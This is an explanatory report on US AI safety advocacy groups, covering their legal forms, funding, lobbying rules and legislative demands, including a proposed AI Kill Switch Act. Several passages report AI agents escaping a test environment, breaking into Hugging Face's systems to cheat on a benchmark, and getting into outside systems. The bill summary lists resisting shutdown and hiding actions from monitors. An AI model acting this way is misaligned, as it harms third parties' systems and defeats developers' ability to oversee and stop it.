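# US AI safety advocacy organisations and how their lobbying strategies differ

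## The organisations, the places they work and the events behind their growth

An AI safety advocacy organisation is a nonprofit that tries to change law or policy mainly because of severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States, several dozen such groups press Congress, state legislatures and voters for rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The groups worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or that it could escape human control. They propose measures ranging from modest requirements, such as publishing a safety plan, to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

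Most of these groups began work in 2023 or later, and few have a real presence in Washington. In *The Flood*, the commentator Leicht found only a handful of advocacy organisations there in mid-2026 and complained that a narrow set of tactics dominated their work. That criticism may be fair to the Washington insiders, but the wider field also includes street protesters, groups that spend money on elections and a group that sues AI companies.

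### Neighbours in the lobby

Technology companies and their trade associations also lobby on AI, on a far larger scale. Funding is the obvious way to tell a safety group from an industry lobby. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the larger Washington groups, takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Encode, which started as a youth movement, refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies.

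AI safety groups cannot always be distinguished from industry groups by their funding. Public First Action, one of the richest safety groups and a nonprofit with its own election committees, accepted $20 million from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the donors who gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleges more broadly that allies of Anthropic back several of the organisations that warn about AI.

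Demands do not settle the matter either. OpenAI announced its support for a California bill on independent auditors in September 2026, at about the moment the governor signed it, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The remaining criterion is motive, which is harder to check than a donor list.

Civil-rights, privacy, labour and child-safety groups are easier to tell apart, because they start from different harms. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, an online directory, lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for AI Safety under "AI safety & alignment" and has a separate heading for ethics, bias and rights, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation as an example. When the progressive group Demand Progress gathered more than 130 organisations against a bill to override state AI laws,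 its adviser spoke of chatbots that had pushed minors towards suicide, pornographic deepfakes and automated decisions about health and jobs. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* lists a service workers' union and a consumer federation among the signers, and its account of the letter hardly mentions catastrophe.

The work of AI safety groups sometimes overlaps with that of other campaigners. Encode helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against deepfake pornography. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, joined Public Citizen and the progressive network Indivisible in asking Congress to investigate OpenAI. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, also signed a letter with Stephen Bannon and dozens of pastors and activists from the Trump movement. The letter asked the president to order safety tests before any frontier model is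 released. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that someone from the Future of Life Institute also signed it.

### Legal forms and kinds of lobbying

US tax and election law determines much of what a group can do. A 501(c)(3) is a charity that can take tax-deductible gifts, may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

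Direct lobbying means asking lawmakers or their staff to support or oppose specific legislation, while grassroots lobbying means asking the public to press lawmakers on such legislation.

Some organisations combine legal forms. HIC, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has both a 501(c)(4) side and a 501(c)(3) side for public education and volunteer training. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that passes money to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects to that arrangement because a 501(c)(4), unlike a super PAC, does not have to name its donors.

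### Where the groups work

Most of the groups with Washington offices concentrate on Congress. The argument for doing so is that federal laws last longer. A new president can cancel an old executive order, and Congress can overrule a state legislature, but Congress seldom repeals its own laws. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) introduced the group to the public in March 2024.

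The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister advocacy organisation of the Center for AI Safety, dates from July 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings. The fund describes its work in terms of national security and lists chip manufacturing as its first priority. The Future of Life Institute has asked Congress to require export licences for high-end chips and to limit military AI around nuclear launch systems.

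The Center for AI Policy, the best-known organisation in the field to have closed, was also based in Washington. It drafted model legislation and briefed congressional offices until it ran out of money. It keeps its legal status, a free bill-review service and a network for young advocates, and its former director still invites donors to revive it.

Encode and the Secure AI Project have put much of their effort into state capitals. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to write it and organising support. Both groups sponsored SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) also traces their campaigns in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all under Republican control. The Secure AI Project also takes sides in elections, which no 501(c)(3) may do. Tom Steyer's campaign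 announced the group's endorsement in *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*.

HIC and PauseAI US focus on the public instead, working through chapters and volunteers. HIC wants AI safeguards to matter to voters by the 2028 election. Public First Action gets involved in elections directly. According to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*, Carson co-founded the group in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, after the founding of a super PAC network that campaigns for lighter regulation.

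The organisations also work in the courts, but less often. Encode filed a brief during the dispute over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California.

| Group | Founded | Legal form | Main arena | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Congress | Rules graded by risk, and more AI expertise in government |
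| Encode | 2020 | Nonprofit | State legislatures, Congress | Published safety measures, incident reports and audits for frontier developers |
| Secure AI Project | By 2025 | Nonprofit that endorses candidates | State legislatures | Safety tests before release, and minimum safety standards |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Congress | Secure computing hardware and curbs on malicious use |
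| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 501(c)(3) | Congress, public opinion | No superintelligence without scientific agreement that it is safe |
| ControlAI | 2023 | British-based nonprofit | Legislators in Britain and the US | A ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI US | 2023 (the wider PauseAI movement) | 501(c)(3) | Local chapters, protests | A treaty to pause frontier training |
| MIRI | 2000 | 501(c)(3) | Public opinion, Congress | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
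| Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | Nonprofit with a separate action arm | Media, Congress, White House | Mandatory tests before release |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Nonprofit think tank | Federal officials | Better security and chip-export enforcement |
| Public First Action | 2025 | 501(c)(4) with linked super PACs | Elections | Transparency, safeguards and chip export controls |
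| HIC | 2026 | 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) | Voters | An agreement not to build AI that people cannot control |
| Center for AI Policy (mostly closed) | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Congress | Government power to see and respond to AI risks |

### How small the field is

The figure advocates quote most often comes from the consumer group Public Citizen. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal disclosures for any mention of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, and counted 6,110 AI lobbyists in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups hired 82% of them.

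The figure of 6,110 counts pairs of lobbyist and client, so a person with five clients counts five times. The number of separate people was 3,570, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) treats the 6,110 as people, which overstates the number of lobbyists by about 70%. The search also includes anyone who reported AI once in the year among many other subjects. Intuit, which sells tax software, ranks fourth with 51 lobbyists, and probably few of them spent much of their time on catastrophic risk. But a keyword search also misses lobbying that filers described in vaguer words.

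The safety groups are still heavily outnumbered. They share the remaining 1,094 pairs with unions, universities and every other kind of advocacy organisation. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists on AI issues, while Encode lists ten staff across all roles.

The gap in lobbying money is just as wide. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. ARI reported $230,000 in an October 2024 disclosure (U.S. Senate, 2024). The comparison is rough because the filings are two years apart, but ARI is among the better-funded groups.

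Steinhauser's statement to the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is too strong. Anthropic, one of the three companies in the count, often favors more regulation than its rivals do, and the safety side had raised substantial money for elections by then. Public First Action reported more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, and by October Curi (2026) had described the influx in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

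### Five dates

- **29 September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models.
- **1 July 2025.** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **21 July 2026.** OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- **8 September 2026.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns in public.
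- **3 November 2026.** Democrats win both chambers of Congress.

The groups learned from SB 1047 what a state would not accept. The bill would have required developers to swear that their models could not carry out attacks causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to have a means of shutting a model down. *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as one of its chief backers. Milder bills did better in the following two years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state proposals stalled, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

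The moratorium vote was a defensive victory that blocked a ten-year ban. Encode says it built and still runs the coalition that opposed the ban.

The groups had lacked a concrete case of an AI system acting outside its developer's control until the Hugging Face incident. An agent running on several OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a benchmark test. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, and OpenAI published its account five days later. Anthropic soon reported that its own models had got into outside systems three times during testing.

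Politicians could use the story without understanding any theory of AI risk. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Representative Lori Trahan used the incidents to call for hearings and for a vote on the FRONTIER Act, her bill on audits of frontier developers, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

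At the end of September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should be liable: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also describes the lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which seeks a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

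Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist who was staying at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Earlier warnings from staff at the two companies had drawn a narrower response from lawmakers.

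Advocates noticed the change in their meetings with lawmakers. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. That month, a meeting with one representative grew until about six had come through the room, asking how much time was left and what to do. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reprints that account along with figures from the pollster David Shor. By Shor's measure, the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week as in the year before, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

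The two shocks explain only part of the growth in AI safety advocacy. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June, before the Hugging Face disclosure, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's election spending. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. Casar had already come to take extinction risk seriously through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and the news then made the issue urgent for him.

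The resignation also brought the groups closer scrutiny. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and have ties to Anthropic personnel. Coxon said the decision was personal. In the same week, Cruz told a television audience that AI was "scary stuff" and voiced support for a bill on catastrophic risks. Both reactions appear in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

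President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax. The House had one week of business left before the midterms, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The November election changed who would write any federal law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill may not care about superintelligence.

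*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. It also relays a report that Trahan might advance a tougher FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

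## Raising money and choosing a legal form

A group that wants to change the law has to decide early whether to become a charity, because charities can raise money more easily but lobby less freely. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible, and some kinds of donor can hardly give to it at all. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post by a former employee of that group, estimates that private foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities) account for more than a third of US giving. The post describes giving to a 501(c)(4) through these channels as at least complicated, though the former employee had not confirmed how strict the barriers are.

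Groups that can manage the extra administration therefore run two organisations, a charity and a 501(c)(4). The charity takes tax-deductible donations and pays for research and public education, while the 501(c)(4) does most of the lobbying.

ARI follows this pattern, with a 501(c)(4) as its main body and a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for the charity over two years (*Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*). ARI also has a political action committee, ARI PAC (2026), which filed a report with the Federal Election Commission shortly before New York's June primary.

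Encode's structure is harder to establish. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists it as a 501(c)(4). The Washington Examiner found that Encode had given $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. A charity could not lawfully have made that donation. Several foundations support Encode, and foundations usually prefer to give to charities, but Encode's donation page does not mention a separate charitable arm.

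### The charity lobbying limit in numbers

By default, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the rule does not define how much is substantial. A charity that loses its tax exemption for lobbying too much owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS, the federal tax authority. Managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%.

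A charity can escape this vagueness by filing a form that places it under section 501(h) of the tax code, which measures lobbying in dollars. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the current formula. For a charity that spends $3 million a year on its charitable purposes, the lobbying allowance builds up as follows:

- 20% of the first $500,000, which is $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000, which is $75,000
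- 10% of the next $500,000, which is $50,000
- 5% of the remaining $1.5 million, which is $75,000

The charity's total lobbying allowance is $300,000. *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* limits grassroots lobbying to a quarter of that, or $75,000. The charity may spend the whole $300,000 on direct lobbying if it does no grassroots lobbying.

If the charity spent $400,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $100,000 above its $300,000 limit. It would lose its tax exemption if its lobbying averaged more than 150% of the limit over four years, which here means more than $450,000 a year. The grassroots limit has its own 150% test.

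The allowance shrinks as a share of spending as a charity grows, from 20% for the smallest charities to 10% at $3 million and just under 6% at $17 million, where it reaches its ceiling of $1 million. A large group that wants to lobby heavily therefore has a strong reason to add a 501(c)(4). ARI had revenue of $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. A charity that spent that much could put $410,000 a year into lobbying. ARI reported $230,000 of lobbying in one quarterly filing to the U.S. Senate that October, so two such quarters would have exceeded that limit. The comparison is approximate, because disclosure law and tax law define lobbying differently.

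The tax definition of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a message to a legislator counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. To count as lobbying, a message to the public generally must also encourage people to act, for instance by giving them a senator's phone number. A charity may publish a study that argues for a bill without using any of its lobbying allowance if the study presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. Answering a committee's written request for technical advice does not use the allowance either.

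Much of what safety groups do falls outside the lobbying limit. A charity can talk to officials about how to enforce existing chip export rules, since this doesn't involve legislation. The limit also applies only to spending, so a volunteer who visits a congressional office unpaid adds little to the total. That suits PauseAI US, a charity with local chapters. But a charity cannot raise its limit by splitting into several charities under the same control, because the IRS adds their lobbying together.

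### Who funds whom

The best-known charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It recommends grants to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of its AI money goes to research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The main exception among advocacy groups is ARI, which has received grants for both its charity and its 501(c)(4).

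Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, is another important source of funding. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies provided most of the group's money. No Omidyar organisation appears on Encode's current list of funders, but the Washington Examiner reports that recent tax filings still show gifts from funders linked to him.

The Future of Life Institute is both an advocate and a funder, and has made a grant to Encode. It has had less need than most groups to raise money because a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it an endowment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has been more willing than most funders to support 501(c)(4) groups. Its recipients include Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy.

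| Group | Funders it names or others report | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, its founders and other individuals | Names without amounts |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute, Heising-Simons Foundation, Archewell Foundation and others | Names without amounts |
| Secure AI Project | None | No donor list |
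| Public First Action | Anthropic | No full donor list |

The ARI and Encode rows draw on Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* and Encode's *Donate*. US law generally keeps the names of a nonprofit's donors out of its public tax return (Congressional Research Service, 2010), so both groups publish more than they have to. The Secure AI Project names none of its donors. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is public, but Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of what Public First Action passed to super PACs came from other donors, whom the group would not name.

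Small donors matter more as evidence of support than as a source of income. Encode says that ordinary employees at every frontier developer have donated to it. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a post by an individual donor, explains a move towards policy advocacy by arguing that technical research will probably not make superintelligent AI safe in time. Individuals can also give to a 501(c)(4) without the complications foundations face.

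Total funding for lobbying was small until recently. The former Center for AI Policy employee found that less than 2% of the AI safety grants on public lists went to direct advocacy. Many grants never appear on those lists, so the employee estimated a range of 1% to 15%. Someone familiar with the funders suggested 2.5%, or about $20 million a year out of some $800 million. These informal estimates date from 2025, and election money has since made them outdated. Public First Action alone had reported four times that $20 million by the middle of 2026.

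### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. Most of them left soon after the organisation hired its first professionals that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer hired as legislative director, ended up running the organisation while still drafting its model bill, and he also wrote its funding applications until October 2024. The group reached its full size of ten in January 2025, but by May it was about to run out of money.

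The group openly told Congress that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and asked for a binding law. Its model bill required private audits of the most capable systems and let a small federal office block a release. In a public appeal for funds that May, Green-Lowe said the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsed about a dozen bills written by others. Three offices had accepted the group's edits to their drafts, though none of those bills passed.

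Green-Lowe did not promise quick results, because he thought Congress would act only after a mass movement had formed or an AI disaster had frightened it. He wanted a finished plan and trusted advisers to be in place by then. The argument is reasonable, but it gave donors very little to check, since a group preparing well for a crisis can look much the same for years as one achieving nothing.

This had not mattered in 2024, when donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that an hour of fundraising paid for a new employee for a year, while finding that employee took 80 hours, so he hired as fast as he could. In 2025, income fell by more than half. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left.

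He saw no good way to cut spending. Salaries and health insurance took up nearly the whole budget, and two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The organisation had tried offering lower pay in 2024, but attracted weak candidates.

The group's legal form made it harder to rescue. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced that it would put limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. A private donor had pledged money to a planned sister charity, but the IRS had not yet processed the paperwork. If the group had become a charity itself, it could have kept about three-quarters of its lobbying, though it would have had to stop endorsing candidates. It reported $77,591 of lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1, or about $310,000 at a yearly rate. A charity with its budget could have spent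 $230,000 a year on lobbying.

Green-Lowe's explanation was that the group's reputation among donors had quietly collapsed for reasons nobody would tell him. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among those that turned him down. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed effective. Others had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding.

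In a post, his former colleague puts more of the blame on the group itself, saying that it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff disagreed about direction. One person who left had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years. The colleague also notes that several other advocacy groups started in the same period without visible trouble raising money, which weakens the theory that funders simply disliked advocacy. But the colleague also argues that funders demanded star-quality leaders from advocacy groups and were more comfortable with researchers.

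Some readers of the appeal thought an outsider could not judge a lobbying group, so the best evidence available was that well-informed funders had refused to fund it. Another suspected that hostile press coverage had made high-profile donors nervous about federal policy work. Green-Lowe had heard of one funder who estimated how much good a group's bills would do and how close they had come to passing. The group could look poor or excellent on that measure, depending on how much credit a donor gives for slightly raising the chance of a very strong law.

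It is unclear which explanation is right, because the funders never published their reasons and the two fullest accounts come from people who worked for the group. Whatever one thinks of advocacy, the group made a mistake when it hired permanent staff using gifts that donors had no obligation to repeat.

### The argument over a few large donors

Critics inside the AI safety movement suspect the big donors of being too gentle with AI companies, while those on the right accuse much the same network of organising a campaign to slow the companies down.

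A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that a group that might really slow AI companies down will struggle for money, because most of the big funders have investments in those companies or close ties to people who do. Curi likewise describes Coefficient Giving as close to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. But the same commenter was unsure that this explained the Center for AI Policy's closure, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded the group although he was an early investor in Anthropic.

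lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, answered several of these complaints from inside Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI policy grants. To show that the money did not buy silence, he posted examples of staff and grantees criticising frontier developers. After a reader questioned some of the names, the colleague who had collected them checked again and found that two of the critics worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples are still relevant, but they concern speech. Whether a donor will pay for lobbying that could hurt an AI company is a different matter, and the grants to ARI are better evidence on that.

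Asked whether the money came with a party preference, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He added that his team sent such proposals to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. His main critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which would leave little for anyone it declined. lukeprog rejected that figure, particularly for AI policy. Even if he was right, a conservative founder reading the exchange would have had good reason to approach other donors first.

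Critics on the right focus on connections among people, donors and nonprofits. The Washington Examiner notes that Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and that the project's policy director also worked there. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that a network of donors and nonprofits linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, planned to exploit the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence includes Encode's funding from both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which the article says Tallinn founded and leads. In fact, he was one of several founders of the institute.

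Shared donors and former employers show that many of these people know one another and think alike, but these ties are weak evidence of a plan. Groups that had been warning about AI for years would have seized on the Hugging Face incident whether or not they shared a donor, and OpenAI itself disclosed what its agents had done.

The groups mostly reply that they are independent and work with both parties. ARI says it runs "fully independently of our donors". Encode told the Washington Examiner that it works with policymakers in both parties, and the Secure AI Project said it supports legislators from both and that many of them approach it first. These statements cannot show how much influence a large donor has in private. Published donation amounts would help, because a group can risk displeasing a foundation that provides a tenth of its income, but probably not one that provides two-thirds.

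New donors may soon reduce the influence of existing ones. Stan forecasts $40 billion a year in new money from the stock-market listings of two AI companies. That is fifty times the 2025 estimate for the whole AI safety field, though the amount depends on share prices. Leicht expects many newly rich employees of frontier developers to spend on policy, and fears that a handful of Washington groups will receive more than they can use well and provoke a backlash. He wants donors to build up a wider range of organisations first.

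More donors of this kind would not remove the conflict of interest, because their wealth would come from the companies the groups want to regulate. Encode accepts gifts from a frontier developer's ordinary employees but refuses them from its executives. After a stock market listing, some of those employees could be richer than many executives elsewhere.

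## Choosing what to ask lawmakers for

The groups' demands range from requiring a company to publish a document to imprisoning people who build prohibited kinds of AI. Several groups appear more than once in the table because they support a mild bill now and want a stronger law later.

| Demand | What a frontier developer would have to do | Groups that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Describe its precautions and report serious failures | Encode, Secure AI Project, Public First Action |
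| Third-party audits | Let an outside body check whether it keeps its commitments | Encode, ARI |
| Binding standards or licensing | Reach a minimum level of safety, or pass a test, before release | ARI, Secure AI Project, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Keep a way to switch its models off, and use it when the government orders | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI, Future of Life Institute, ControlAI |
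| A pause | Stop training more capable models for a time | PauseAI US |
| A ban on superintelligence | Never build it, or wait until certain conditions hold | ControlAI, MIRI, Future of Life Institute |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Some companies would find emergency powers less of a burden than licensing, because they would need a licence for each new model but might never receive a shutdown order.

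Members of Congress have proposed bills for most of these demands, and a few milder than anything in the table. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced one in September 2026 that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work out how to track and control AI agents, WLRN reports. S. 2938 would set binding rules, requiring the Department of Energy to test any system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senator Mark Warner wanted the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models before their release, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes.

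### ARI's objections to SB 53 as a national model

In a November 2025 memo, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI explained why it wants more than transparency. California's SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments. It also requires them to report major incidents to the government and makes them legally accountable for keeping their own promises. ARI called the law a good first step but listed four things it lacks.

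Nobody routinely checks whether a company does what it promised, so California's attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from staff and suspicion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expected this to catch only flagrant cases, so it wanted third-party audits, which legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already proposed.

SB 53 also sets no required level of safety. A company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Companies could also drop inconvenient promises by publishing a new policy. Even a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty to reduce it. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable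 risk of catastrophe. It also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set standards.

California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can soon update an outdated definition. Congress may need years to amend a law, even when its members agree on the change. ARI therefore wanted an agency that could adjust which models and developers the law covers, and federal experts with the authority to act when a catastrophe is close.

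Only the point about amendment separates a federal law from a state law, since the other gaps exist in California too. That difference explains how a group can welcome a modest law in California and oppose the same text in Congress. In the memo, ARI did not estimate what audits would cost under the alternative, or explain how an agency would decide that a risk had become unreasonable.

### The groups that want to stop superintelligence

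ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence. It argues that such a system could cause human extinction no matter who built it, so a law that bound only American companies would not be enough. ControlAI also refuses to support policies that do not deal with extinction risk, and gives deregulation of AI and moratoriums on AI data centres as examples.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed such a moratorium in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", which sounds close to ControlAI's cause. But many of the bill's conditions concern other things and would not prevent a data centre from being used to train a superintelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*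 (2026), new data centres must not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, their builders must use union labour, and local people must be able to reject them.

ControlAI's main demand is a ban on superintelligence, but it will evidently accept a partial measure that gives people more control over dangerous AI. It endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who runs its US work, called that bill "a great step in the right direction" and added that extinction risk needed more work. In Britain, ControlAI has turned this demand for a ban into the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members of parliament very rarely become law.

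MIRI came to lobbying from research, and in November 2023 its chief executive still introduced it to senators as a research nonprofit (Bourgon, *Written statement*, 2023). MIRI wants an international halt, but it has since helped with a far milder proposal, the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, on which Nate Soares advised Representative Brad Sherman. The bill is premised on the claim that almost nobody is studying the truly catastrophic risks. Soares and Sherman agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Sherman's office dismissed any future pause as unlikely in its announcement.

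The Future of Life Institute first asked for something close to the pause that PauseAI US seeks by treaty. In an open letter in March 2023, it called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a statement in October 2025, it went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition has no end date, but it could be lifted if those conditions were met, unlike the permanent ban that Sanders later proposed.

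### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would provide much of the emergency power that ARI had found missing from SB 53. It covers companies that offer customers a model whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at ordinary cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from such models in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually.

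A covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. It would also have 15 days to report any "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
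- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the department could order the company to restrict the model or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At $20 million a day, 25 days of penalties would equal the annual revenue of a company that only just met the revenue threshold.

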